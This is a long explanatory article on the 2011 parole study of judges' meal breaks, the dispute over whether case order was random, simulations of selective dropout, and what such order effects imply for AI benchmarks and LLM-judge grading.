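# The 2011 parole study of judges' meal breaks, and what non-random order can do to AI benchmarks and LLM judges

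## What did the 2011 parole study find, and what did it assume about order?

The "hungry judge effect" is a reported tendency of judges to rule more harshly the longer they have sat since their last meal break. The idea comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which compared about a thousand parole rulings in Israel with the order in which the judges made them. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none near its end. The rate climbed back after the judge had eaten.

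Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who had edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, retold the finding the same year in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The paper, by Danziger and colleagues, now has 1,012 citations in Scopus. Legal writers still use it, though *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on law and AI, cites it next to a letter from critics, who argued that the cases did not come up in random order. A later objection was that the timing of the breaks could produce much of the curve without any bias in the judges. Two of the original researchers returned to the same setting with newer court files in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025).

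The question is whether the judges showed an order effect, meaning that a case's position in a sequence changed how it was judged, even though the case itself was the same. Researchers who test AI models also have a grader, now often another AI model, score long sequences of items. If the scores vary with position, they too have to work out whether position caused the difference.

### The boards and their working day

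Danziger and colleagues took up an old dispute in legal theory. Formalists hold that judges apply legal reasons to the facts of a case in a rational, almost mechanical way. Realists say that psychological, political and social factors also influence rulings, a view that opponents caricature as the belief that justice is "what the judge ate for breakfast". The researchers could test something close to this caricature with parole boards, because their judges decide many short cases in a row and take meal breaks at times an observer can record.

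The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges, with an average of 22.5 years' experience, made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two boards that serve four major prisons and handle about 40% of all parole requests in Israel. A criminologist and a social worker sit with each judge as advisers. Of the rulings, 78% concerned parole itself. In the rest, a parolee asked for different terms, such as the removal of a tracking device, or a prisoner asked for different conditions of imprisonment, such as a move to another prison.

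A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, about 22 on average. Cases took roughly six minutes each, though the longest took 40. Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions, and the judge decided when to take each break. The morning snack, a sandwich and fruit, began between 9:49 and 10:27 and lasted 38 minutes on average. Lunch began between 12:46 and 14:10 and lasted 57 minutes on average. The snack came after an average of 7.8 cases and lunch after another 11.4, but one morning session ended after two cases and another ran to 28.

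For each ruling, the researchers recorded the time of day, the case's place in the sequence and the legal facts in the file. The legal facts were the severity of the crime on a seven-step scale, the months already served, the number of earlier imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to enter on release.

They then sorted every outcome into "accept" or "reject". The "reject" group included both final refusals and decisions to defer the matter to a later date, and deferrals made up 48.4% of the group. Since the boards rejected 64.2% of requests by this count, about 36% of all rulings were favourable, 33% were refusals and 31% were deferrals. Danziger and colleagues reasoned that a deferral leaves the prisoner where he was, so it belongs with the refusals as a decision for the status quo. That is a fair description of the prisoner's position, at least until the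 review about a month later, but it is less clearly a measure of harshness. If boards deferred more cases late in a session because of missing reports, for example, the favourable rate would fall although nobody had become stricter.

### The fall within a session

The share of favourable rulings, plotted by case position, starts each session at about 0.65, falls gradually to nearly zero, and jumps back to about 0.65 after the break. This saw-tooth pattern, which appears three times in the day, made the paper famous.

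The end of each decline in the graph rests on few cases, because sessions differed in length and only the long ones had a tenth or twelfth case. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) reanalysed the same 1,112 rulings in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*. The average position within a session was 5.4, and three quarters of the rulings came at the seventh position or earlier. Danziger and colleagues drew the graph from the first 95% of the data in each session to leave out late positions with few cases. This cut removes cases by their position, and Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, later found by simulation that it can steepen a decline.

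A comparison of similar prisoners shows a smaller but still large drop. Among men with a rehabilitation programme, no earlier imprisonment and 4 to 12 months served, 61% of those in the first three places of a session got a favourable ruling, compared with 27% of those in the last three. The authors gave these figures as an illustration from part of the data and used a logistic regression for the main test.

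Logistic regression is the usual tool for an outcome that is either yes or no. It works with odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so that a 65% chance equals odds of about 1.9 to 1. In simplified form the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βx + γz

Here p is the chance of a favourable ruling, α is the judge's leniency, x is the case's place in the sequence, and z is the facts in the prisoner's file. The procedure finds the weights β and γ that best fit the rulings. Daljord and colleagues describe the model as a judge who adds up all the considerations, including some unrecorded ones, and grants the request when the total passes a threshold. If place in the sequence doesn't affect the ruling, β should be near zero.

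Danziger and colleagues used a statistical model that included a running count of the day's decisions, markers for the three sessions and a separate marker for each of the first three cases in a session. It also included the four legal facts and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. In the simplest version, the odds of a favourable ruling fell by about 7.5% with each further decision in the day. The first case of the day had odds 2.3 times as high as its place in the count would predict, the first case after the snack 2.9 times, and the first case after lunch almost 18 times.

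These weights are less regular than the smooth saw-tooth on the graph. Of the nine markers for early cases, six differ from zero at the conventional 5% level, and the marker for the third case after lunch has the wrong sign. The lift is consistent for the first case after a break, but for the second and third it appears in some sessions and not others. A separate test found a steady downward trend between breaks, whichever way the authors counted position, and the main results barely changed when they left out requests that did not concern parole or dropped any one judge. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at its end.

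Only two legal facts consistently influenced the rulings. Each earlier imprisonment lowered the odds of a favourable ruling by about a fifth. A rehabilitation programme raised them greatly, but 98.3% of prisoners had one, so that estimate depends on the about 19 who did not. The gravity of the crime, time served, ethnicity and sex made little difference.

The authors also tested whether judges had a quota, expecting to grant a certain number of requests a day and turning strict once they reached it. They added the share of favourable rulings so far that day as a variable. A quota should give this variable a negative weight, but the weight was positive, meaning that a judge who had granted a larger share of requests so far that day was more likely to grant the next one.

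### A cautious appeal to mental depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on research into mental depletion to explain the curve. This is the idea that making choices uses up a limited mental resource and leaves people more likely to accept the default, which for a parole judge is to leave the prisoner in prison. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts averaged 90 words against 47, which fits the idea that refusing is easier.

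The researchers claimed less than the study's reputation suggests. They noted that they could not separate the effects of eating and resting because every break included food. They did not measure the judges' mood and had no direct measure of their mental resources. In Corbyn's report for *Nature*, *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Levav said that the data were "extremely suggestive" of a causal link but did not put one beyond doubt.

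The study offers little support for hunger as the cause, despite the effect's popular name, the "hungry judge effect." When the model included both minutes since the break and number of cases since the break, only the number of cases mattered. The authors took this as a hint that deciding cases wears judges down more than the passing of time does, and hunger presumably depends on time. But the two measures are so closely correlated (0.72) that the result is only weak evidence against hunger.

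The depletion explanation also has a problem, which Daljord and colleagues identified from the quota check. If granting parole is the more tiring choice, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less inclined to grant another. The rulings show the opposite. A model can produce this pattern artificially if it assumes that all judges grow strict at the same rate when they don't, so Daljord and colleagues fitted a separate rate for each judge. The tendency shrank by about half. Two of the eight judges still clearly contradicted the theory, one arguably fitted all its predictions, and the evidence on the others was unclear. A looser notion of fatigue is still consistent with these results, mainly because it rules out so little. The whole analysis assumed that the order of cases was random.

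### Why the authors treated order as unrelated to the cases

The order of the parole cases wasn't set by lottery, but it could still be random in the sense that matters here. An order is random in this sense if it is unrelated to anything about the cases that could affect the outcome. Every position in the queue would then hold the same mix of strong and weak requests, so judges who respond only to the merits should grant parole at the same rate throughout. A rate that rose or fell with position would be evidence that something other than the merits affected the rulings. Chatziathanasiou (2022) therefore argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the study's validity depends on the order being random.

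A case's place within a session depends on when the prisoner's case is heard and when the judge last stopped to eat. Danziger and colleagues defended their assumptions about both.

The researchers argued that judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. A clerk supplied those details only when the prisoner appeared before the board, so a judge could not time a break to fall just before a promising case. The severity of the crime in the previous case did not predict a break either. The breaks varied so much in start time and length that prison staff could hardly have planned around them.

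They reported that a case's place in the queue depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the proceedings, and they left by another door, so those still waiting did not learn how many prisoners had gone before or whether the judge had eaten. In surveys after the main data collection, neither lawyers nor board members showed any awareness that position affected rulings. In Corbyn's report, Levav added that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

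The authors then checked for deliberate ordering by plotting the average severity of offence, number of previous imprisonments, months served and share of prisoners with a rehabilitation programme against the cases' position in the order. They found no sign of it. Prisoners with previous convictions tended to come slightly later in the day, but the tendency was not significant within a session, so it could not explain the jump after each break.

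This argument is reasonable but has a gap. People who do not know about the effect have no reason to exploit it by gaming the queue, but ordinary office routine can still sort the cases by accident. A rule about lawyers' arrival times also does not determine when prisoners without lawyers are heard, and the 2011 regression had no variable for legal representation. The critics raised this point directly in their letter. Before it appeared, Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judicial decisions at Cornell, told Corbyn that the result looked too neat and that the judges might have ordered their cases without the researchers noticing. The check on the files cannot rule this out because it covers only what the files record. Daljord and colleagues, who had the full data and also found no sorting on the recorded facts, still concluded that they could not directly test the assumption of random order.

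### Three ways to get a falling curve

A downward curve can come from a real order effect. Suppose a clerk puts the same file, under different names, into two hundred sessions, as the first case in half of them and the last case in the rest. The board grants the request in 60 of the hundred sessions where it comes first and in 30 of the hundred where it comes last. Because the file was the same each time, its position must have affected the rulings.

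A confounder, a factor that influences both a case's position and its outcome, can produce a similar curve by making position seem to matter. Suppose a board hears four prisoners from a low-security wing and four from a high-security wing. On the merits, it grants three of the four low-security requests and one of the four high-security requests. If the low-security prisoners are always heard first because their van arrives first, the favourable rate drops from 75% in the first half of the session to 25% in the second, though each prisoner would have had the same answer at any hour. If the order were shuffled, both halves would average 50% over many such days. An analyst who has recorded each prisoner's wing can also remove the slope by comparing prisoners within each wing. If nobody recorded the wing, no regression can adjust for it.

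Selective dropout is harder to see. It happens when cases drop out of late positions, or out of the data, at a rate that depends on their outcome. Suppose a board's sessions last exactly fifteen minutes, and a grant takes ten minutes and a refusal five. Half of all requests deserve a grant, the order is random and the judge never tires. The clerk can guess from the thickness of a file how long the case will take. When the next case won't fit in the remaining time, the clerk closes the session and sends that case, and any behind it, to another board. The board sits eight times, and each of the eight possible sequences of grants and refusals in three cases comes up once.

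| Place in the session | Sessions that reach it | Grants | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Second case | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Third case | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The grant rate falls from a half to zero, even though no prisoner was harmed by being heard late. After one grant, five minutes remain, which is enough time only for a refusal. A third case fits only if all three are refusals. The merits of the requests therefore determine which positions they can occupy, whereas the curve seems to show position determining the outcome.

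The pattern in this example depends on the invented clerk's foresight. If the judge starts whichever file is next and runs over time when necessary, every position goes back to 50%. How much foresight real boards had is debatable, since the judges did not see files in advance. But favourable rulings in the parole data did take about two minutes longer than unfavourable ones, which is another ingredient of the pattern, and Glöckner built his simulation of an unbiased judge on that difference. An analyst can also cause dropout afterwards by trimming cases from the ends of sessions.

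Statistical controls can remove the effect of a confounder that someone has measured, but they may do nothing about dropout. In the example above, the long and short files differ in how long the right answer takes, and they need not differ in the gravity of the offence, months served or any other recorded fact.

### Test items, graders and runs

Testing an AI model involves the same elements. To find out how well a model answers medical questions, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, a developer runs it on an evaluation set, a collection of test items used to score it. Some items have an answer key, but others, such as requests for a summary or advice, need someone to judge the quality of the output. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that grades the outputs of AI models.

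In single-answer grading, an LLM judge gives one answer a score or a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in LLM judges, calls these pointwise and pairwise judging and adds a listwise form, in which the judge handles a whole list at once.

A parole case corresponds to a test item, the board to the grader, and a session to a run, meaning one pass through the evaluation set. Pairwise grading adds a kind of position that the boards did not have, because each decision compares two answers and one must come first. The explanations for a falling curve also carry over. An LLM judge might score an answer lower because of what came just before it, which would be an order effect. An evaluation set might list its easy items first, making difficulty a confounder. Or a run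 might reach its time limit during the long, hard items, leaving a score based on the short ones.

The parallel is in the method, not the mechanism, because models, unlike judges, do not get hungry or tired. A model that grades each item in a separate request has no memory of the previous one unless someone includes it in the new prompt. Earlier decisions can have a large effect when they are in the prompt. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that a model's approvals shift towards the recorded outcomes of past cases.

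Chatziathanasiou observed that writers on law and technology often cite the hungry judges as a reason to introduce automated decision aids, arguing that machines don't get hungry or tired. Using a machine rules out only that explanation of the parole curve. A badly sorted queue or a run that loses its longest items will still distort an automated grader's scores.

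## Was the order of the parole cases random?

In a letter that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published later in 2011, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued that the order was not random. They did not dispute that favourable rulings became rarer as a session went on, but they argued that the boards' routine put weaker requests near the end. Favourable rulings could therefore become rarer even if the judges were equally lenient throughout.

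They examined the data Danziger and colleagues supplied and added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days. They also interviewed lawyers, a judge who sat on a parole panel, and officials. Glöckner describes these interviews as informal, which makes them weak evidence of how often something happened. They were still a sensible way to learn about office routine, because a habit of calling some prisoners last might not appear in the prisoners' files.

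### Prisons, lawyers and the end of the list

According to the critics, the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and to start on another prison after it. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Lawyers with several clients also chose the order of their cases, and Chatziathanasiou notes that they may well have started with the strongest.

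Hearing one prison at a time could explain why the favourable rate recovers after a meal. Each prison's list starts with represented prisoners and ends with unrepresented ones, so if the board eats between lists, the rate jumps after the meal because a new list has begun. If a board instead heard all the day's represented prisoners first and all the unrepresented ones last, the rate would fall only once, over the whole day. The explanation requires a new list after every break, so on a day when a board heard only two prisons, it could account for only one of the two recoveries.

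This routine would also undermine the claim that the timing of breaks was unrelated to the cases. Danziger and colleagues had found that the severity of the crime in the preceding case did not predict a break. But if judges stopped at the end of a prison's list, the last case before a break would tend to involve a prisoner without a lawyer. Checking severity would not reveal this unless prisoners without lawyers had also committed noticeably more or less serious crimes.

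The lawyers' choice of order would have a more limited effect. Suppose three lawyers each have three clients, with 60%, 40% and 20% chances of parole, and present them from strongest to weakest. The chances in the session then run 60, 40, 20, 60, 40, 20, 60, 40, 20. Because the session starts with a strong case, this habit could help explain the higher odds for the first case after a break, but not the steady decline between breaks, since each third of the session averages 40%.

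### How large a fall representation could cause

The critics' figures put a ceiling on what representation can explain by itself. Let *s* be the share of prisoners at a given place in the session who have a lawyer. If judges respond only to the cases, and position makes no difference, the expected favourable rate at that place is

35*s* + 15(1 − *s*) = 15 + 20*s* per cent.

If everyone at the start has a lawyer (*s* = 1) and nobody at the end does (*s* = 0), the rate falls 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%. The published curve falls much further, from about 65% to nearly zero. The critics said only that unrepresented prisoners *usually* went last, and incomplete sorting produces a smaller drop. If the share with a lawyer went from 90% at the start to 30% at the end, the rate would fall from 33% to 21%.

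Having a lawyer roughly triples the odds of a favourable ruling at these rates, whereas Glöckner calculates that a fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% is a 35-fold change in the odds. Representation alone therefore cannot explain a fall that large.

The start of the curve, however, is harder for the critics to explain than the end. The latest positions held few cases. If a position has five cases, each with a 15% chance of success, there is a 44% probability that none succeeds, so a rate of zero there would be unremarkable. The study covered 50 days, so the rate for the first position in each of the three daily sessions is based on about fifty cases. A success rate of 35% would give 17 or 18 favourable rulings in fifty, while the graph implies about 32. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Either unusually strong requests came first or the judges were more lenient after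 a break.

The figures also don't match. Danziger and colleagues counted about 36% of all 1,112 rulings as favourable, but a mix of prisoners who win 35% of the time and prisoners who win 15% of the time can't average more than 35%. The two rates must therefore come at least partly from other cases or from another way of counting. If they come only from the 227 added decisions, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Both groups may have done better in the original data, which would make the high starting rate a little easier to explain. Even then, sorting by representation could not produce a fall larger than the gap between the two groups.

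Legal representation could account for much more of the fall from 61% to 27% that Danziger and colleagues found among men with similar files. A threefold difference in the odds of parole would lower the rate from 61% to about 34%, which is most of the fall, but only if every man in the early places had a lawyer and no man in the late places did.

### Leaving out the deferrals

Danziger and colleagues had counted deferrals as rejections. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard recalculated the original data without deferrals and reported that the share of favourable decisions fell from about 75% to 42%, so the board still favoured many of the late requests it decided.

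Deferrals cannot explain all of the difference between the two curves. A position with no favourable rulings has a favourable rate of zero whether or not deferrals count, so the 42% must cover a wider group of late cases than the lowest points on the original graph. Grouping cases flattens a curve by itself. The comparison of similar men also grouped several positions, and it found a fall of 34 points with deferrals counted as rejections, close to the critics' 33 points without them. The two comparisons cover different prisoners, but their similar results suggest that much of the apparent flattening comes from grouping positions.

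The 33-point fall leaves out deferrals, so the success rates for prisoners with and without counsel must leave them out too to show how much of the fall representation could explain. The rates of 35% and 15% are too low to exclude deferrals, since about 52% of the requests that the boards decided in the original data succeeded. If these rates count deferrals as failures, converting them depends on how often the board deferred each group's cases. The table converts them using three invented sets of deferral rates, all near the 31% of rulings that were deferrals in the original data. The last column gives the fall in a session that starts with only represented prisoners and ends with only unrepresented ones.

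| Deferred, with counsel | Deferred, without counsel | Success in decided cases, with counsel | Success in decided cases, without counsel | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| 40% | 25% | 58% | 20% | 38 points |
| 25% | 40% | 47% | 25% | 22 points |

Complete sorting by representation could therefore produce a fall about as large as the one the critics reported, particularly if boards deferred represented prisoners' cases more often. If sorting were only partial, with the represented share dropping from 90% to 30%, the falls would shrink to between 13 and 23 points. The success rates still do not match the reported ones, since none of these sessions starts near 75% or ends as high as 42%. For representation to explain the whole fall, prisoners with counsel would need to have won at least 75% of their decided cases and prisoners without counsel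 at most 42%.

Leaving out deferrals can also hide a real order effect. Suppose a fresh judge with ten requests grants four, refuses four and defers two. Later, the judge is tired and postpones anything difficult, so ten equally strong requests end in two grants, two refusals and six deferrals. With deferrals counted as rejections, the favourable rate falls from 40% to 20%. Without them it is 50% both times, even though two prisoners who would have won earlier in the session now have to wait. Missing paperwork late in the day could produce the same numbers. Reporting grants, refusals and deferrals separately for each position in the session would show which outcome had changed, but finding the reason for the deferrals would take further evidence.

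### The authors' reply

In a short reply, Danziger and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They denied that the order depended on which prison a prisoner came from and repeated that it depended on when the lawyers arrived. They wrote that cases in which one lawyer represented several prisoners were too rare to affect the analysis. They also added legal representation to their regression and reported that the downward trend remained.

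Chatziathanasiou points out that the study had data on the prison of origin for only five of its 50 days. Those days would include ten meal breaks and, at the average workload, about 110 cases. This sample could show that boards did not always finish one prison's cases before eating, but it is much weaker evidence against the critics' claim, which was that boards tried to do so and presumably sometimes failed.

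The rule about lawyers' arrival is consistent with the claim that unrepresented prisoners went last, and may even explain it, since a clerk who calls cases as lawyers turn up could easily leave prisoners without lawyers until the end. The rule also does not guarantee that the represented prisoners come in random order. If lawyers who prepare well also tend to arrive early, the stronger requests will come first without anyone arranging it.

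This may also explain how the critics' interviewees could describe a routine while the boards' secretary said the order was arbitrary. An order can be arbitrary, in that nobody chose it based on the merits of the cases, and still be related to those merits.

The answer about shared counsel is stronger, if the count it relies on is correct. Sharing counsel would mostly have affected the first case in a session even if it were frequent, and if it was rare, it could have changed the average over 50 days only slightly.

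### What controlling for counsel could show

The added control for representation was the most important part of the reply because it addressed the confounder that the critics considered most important. If representation had produced the whole trend, and the records captured representation well, the control should have made the trend disappear, but the authors reported that the trend remained.

The researchers did not report whether the trend became smaller once they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner thinks it is unlikely to have stayed the same size, given how representation was related to both position and outcome. This matters because a trend can shrink a great deal and still be statistically significant. In the 2011 regression, the odds of a favorable ruling fell by about 7.5% with each decision. That fall alone would lower a 65% chance to about 46% after ten more decisions.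 If representation accounted for half of it, the odds would fall by about 4% per decision, and the chance would be about 56% after ten. The trend would remain in either case, but the smaller one would be a much weaker reason to worry about parole hearings.

Controlling for a confounder can also leave part of its effect in place when the records measure it in rough categories or with error, as Glöckner points out. His example is the severity of the offence, but whether a prisoner had a lawyer is a rough category too. Suppose half of the represented prisoners have a lawyer who has prepared for weeks, and they win 50% of the time. The other half have a lawyer who met them that morning, and they win 20% of the time. The average is 35%, the figure in the critics' letter. If the well-prepared lawyers arrive first, the success rate among represented prisoners falls from 50% to 20% during the session.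 A regression that records only whether a prisoner had a lawyer would attribute this fall to position in the session.

Errors in the records cause a similar problem. Suppose 80% of prisoners in the first half of a session have a lawyer and 20% in the second half do, and use the letter's success rates of 35% with a lawyer and 15% without. The favourable rate falls from 31% to 19%, a 12-point drop unrelated to the judge. With perfect records, comparing only prisoners with the same representation would remove the whole drop. If 5% of the records are wrong about the lawyer, a drop of about 3 points remains among prisoners recorded as having a lawyer, and the same among those recorded as having none. If 20% are wrong, about 9 points remain in each group. There is no evidence that the study's records were this poor, and a 20% error rate would be surprising for something as simple as whether a prisoner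 had a lawyer. The calculation shows only that a significant trend can remain after adjusting for a factor and still be caused by that factor.

Chatziathanasiou considers the reply inconclusive partly because it cannot rule out that an unobserved variable influenced the results. That standard is too strict, since no study can meet it when the researchers do not control the order of the cases. He also asks how strong the effect of order is after accounting for representation, which the authors could have answered with a single number from the regression they had already run.

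The exchange established that the arrival rule alone did not justify treating the order as random, and that an analysis of these rulings needed to include representation. On the critics' own figures, representation could not be the sole cause of a fall from 65% to nearly zero. The exchange did not determine how much of the trend was due to the judges, or whether unrecorded differences between cases could explain everything that representation did not. Later parole data on whether a lawyer was present allow a better test of the critics' main claim. But even a complete record of lawyers would not show whether judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, a possibility Glöckner later simulated. Rachlinski, who had suspected hidden ordering before the letter appeared, told Corbyn that he wanted to see a similar result from another group of judges before he believed the finding was of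 general importance.

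## Could an unbiased judge produce the same curve?

Even if the order of cases had been random, a judge who ruled only on the merits could have produced a falling curve. Glöckner showed this by simulating a judge who never tires or makes errors, but who avoids starting a case that would run into the meal break. Favourable rulings take longer, so this habit keeps many of them out of the last places in a session, an effect called selective dropout.

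Glöckner could not compare the simulated judge with the actual rulings. Danziger and colleagues were willing to share their data, but the people who had given them access did not allow it. The simulation therefore shows what a board could have done, given the averages in the 2011 paper.

### Sixty minutes and a case that does not fit

The simulation starts with 10,000 cases in random order. Each has a 36% chance of being favourable, the same share as in the court data. The program fixes this outcome before placing the case in a session, so position cannot affect it. It then assigns each case a length. These lengths average 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, as in the real hearings, and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

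The judge works through the list and keeps a running total of the time. If the next case would bring the total to 60 minutes or more, the judge takes a break, resets the total to zero, and then hears that case. The judge controls only when the breaks happen, not the order of the cases.

Suppose five minutes remain. Glöckner calculates that 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones are short enough to fit. Out of 1,000 cases, 360 are favourable and 640 unfavourable, so about 43 favourable and 294 unfavourable cases would fit. Favourable cases make up only 13% of those that fit, compared with 36% of all cases. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of time, using the same settings.

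| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Late positions have low favourable rates because the judge usually reaches them with little time left. The simulated sessions range from one to 14 cases, so the eighth case may come in the middle of one session and at the end of another. Averaging over many sessions therefore spreads the drop in favourable rates over several positions.

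### Why the first case after a break does better

Cases that do not fit before the break are more likely to be favourable than cases that do. With five minutes left, 317 of the 360 favourable cases and 346 of the 640 unfavourable ones are too long. If the judge has to hold a case over until after the break, it has a 48% chance of being favourable.

The figure is similar when averaged over all possible remaining times. The 360 favourable cases take 2,653 minutes and the 640 unfavourable ones take 3,334, so favourable cases are 36% of the list but 44% of the hearing time. If the hour runs out at a moment unrelated to the cases, there is a 44% chance that the case it would interrupt is favourable, and the judge holds that case over. This agrees with the simulation, where sessions start at a favourable rate of about 45%.

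The same arithmetic shows why the simulated sessions cannot start at 65%, as the real ones did. The 44% depends on how common favourable rulings are and how long each kind of case takes on average, and hardly at all on how much individual cases vary. For the simulation to reach 65%, favourable hearings would have to last 3.3 times as long as unfavourable ones, but in the court data they lasted only 1.4 times as long. Better foresight would not help, because the simulation already gives the judge the exact length of the next case.

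Glöckner suggests that boards may sometimes have planned for several cases at once, for example by leaving a whole prison's list until after the meal. This could also raise the favourable rate in the second and third places, which the simple version leaves near the average.

If this account is right, sessions should open with long cases, because the cases that judges hold over tend to be long. Real hearings averaged about 6 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 5. If judges knew the lengths in advance and followed the rule strictly, the first case after a break would last about 10 minutes on average.

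### Hearing lengths and the size of the fall

The standard deviation of 2 minutes is much smaller than the real one. Glöckner chose it because a larger value would have given many cases a negative length. He also ran a version with a Weibull distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. He considers this version more realistic and reports that it produced the same general pattern.

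However, the choice considerably affects the size of the fall. With Glöckner's Weibull settings, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit into the last five minutes, so 28% of the cases that fit would be favourable, compared with 13% in the first version. This share never drops below 25%, however little time remains, so the expected fall from first case to last is at most about 19 percentage points, compared with about 45 in the first version. If a late position has no favourable rulings at all, that is due to chance in a small group, and Glöckner notes that the simulated rates fluctuate at late positions for this reason.

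### A judge who cannot see what comes next

The real judges did not see files in advance, but Glöckner replies that they would need only a rough idea of a case's length, not its details or the likely ruling. They could estimate the length from the amount of paper, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer. Staff might also have given hints without meaning to. He cites the 1911 study of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended movements. Still, he concedes that foresight in many cases is a relatively strong assumption.

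He therefore tested a judge who starts whichever case is next, finishes it, and takes a break once the session has passed its time limit. With this judge the fall disappears, because the time elapsed no longer affects which kind of case the judge hears next.

The fall came back, at about 15 points, when Glöckner added a slight correlation between successive rulings (0.10) and cut the last 5% of cases from each session. If the judge can't foresee how long a case will take, the last case in a session is the one that ran over the time limit, and it is more likely than average to be favourable. Cutting it therefore removes favourable rulings from late positions. Glöckner overstates this by writing that the last case is more likely to be favourable than unfavourable. The averages imply a 44% chance, but the argument holds as long as the chance is above the 36% average.

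He added the cut to copy the one that Danziger and colleagues had made for their graph. He thought they had removed the end of each session, but they may instead have pooled all the morning sessions, for example, and left out the highest positions. That would shorten the curve without changing the remaining points, and it fits their aim of leaving out positions with few cases.

Daljord and colleagues replotted the original rulings, keeping every position that had at least two cases. The favourable rate still fell from about 60% to about zero within a session. The cut therefore cannot explain most of the curve, and selective dropout could play a large part only if the judges had some foresight.

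### What the simulation leaves over

Glöckner estimates that a rational judge's time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, compared with about 65 in the published curve. He acknowledges that the gap arises mainly because the simulated rates are too low at the start of each session.

The start of the day is especially hard to explain. In the simulation, a case that does not fit into a day's last session becomes the first case of the next day. A real board was unlikely to postpone a case to another day and another panel just because time was short. Glöckner suggests that the first prisoner of the day may have been particularly likely to have a lawyer present, but this leads back to the dispute over non-random order.

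The real rate also fell more smoothly than the simulated one. The simulated rate drops sharply after the first case, stays fairly level because almost every case fits while ten minutes or more remain, and drops again near the end.

Glöckner acknowledges another weakness in his account. Because it depends on a case's position, it cannot easily explain why favourable rulings also became rarer with time since the break. But in his simulation, the minutes left determine whether a case fits, and the number of earlier cases matters only because those cases used up time. Selective dropout should therefore make minutes since the break a better predictor than position. In the court data, position was the better predictor, and Daljord and colleagues estimated the separate effect of minutes at almost exactly zero. This counts against selective dropout as the main cause if the minutes were counted only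 up to the start of each case. If they included the case itself, the longer hearings for favourable rulings could have hidden a decline in those rulings over time.

### Is the fall too large for a psychological cause?

The size of the fall is itself an argument against mental depletion. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For an outcome that is either yes or no, they can estimate it from the odds ratio:

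*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π.

For the 35-fold change in the odds between 65% and 5%, *d* is about 1.96. By convention, 0.8 already counts as large.

Daniël Lakens, an experimental psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argued in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017) that no psychological mechanism could produce such a large effect. The effect is about as large as the height difference between Dutch men and women aged 21, which averages 13 centimetres. A randomly chosen man from that group is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. Lakens reasoned that if hunger impaired decisions this much, everyone would already know, and schools would not teach before lunch, surgeons would not operate then and driving at that hour would be illegal.

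He also compared the parole curve with a large review of effects in social psychology. The typical effect in that review is 0.43, according to *Effect Sizes*, a textbook chapter in which Lakens repeats the argument. The few effects near 2 are close to true by definition. For example, personality traits are stable over time (1.76), and a jury's verdict tends to be the one most jurors favoured at the start (1.62).

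But the figure of 1.96 depends heavily on which cases are compared. It comes from the two ends of the curve, and the late end has few cases. If the final rate were 1% instead of 5%, *d* would be about 2.9. The fall from 61% to 27% among men with similar files gives a *d* of only 0.8, as does the critics' fall from 75% to 42% without deferrals. An effect of that size is large but possible.

A small change in a judge's mental state can also produce a large standardised difference. Suppose a hungry judge decides at noon to postpone every case left on the list. The favourable rate drops from 65% to zero at once, since the 2011 study counted deferrals as rejections. Hunger causes the drop, but the drop is so large because the judge treats all the remaining cases alike. The comparison with driving and surgery works best as an argument against depletion, which would be a general loss of ability.

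Lakens's conclusion changed between the two texts. The essay said that psychologists should dismiss the finding unless someone could show a mechanism large enough to explain it. The chapter concludes that a confounder must have caused the effect and points to the non-random order of cases. This is more useful, because the judges did make these rulings and the pattern needs explaining. But the effect's implausible size is only evidence against the proposed cause and doesn't show which other cause is right. Sorting by representation, selective dropout and a modest order effect could all have contributed to the curve. Daljord and colleagues were more cautious, agreeing that the size casts doubt on depletion as the sole cause but testing the theory anyway.

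### How large is mental depletion in experiments?

Psychologists usually call the proposed effect ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the standard experiment in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. One group starts with a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of words that spell other colours. The other group does an easy version in which the word and ink match. Both groups then do a second task that takes self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

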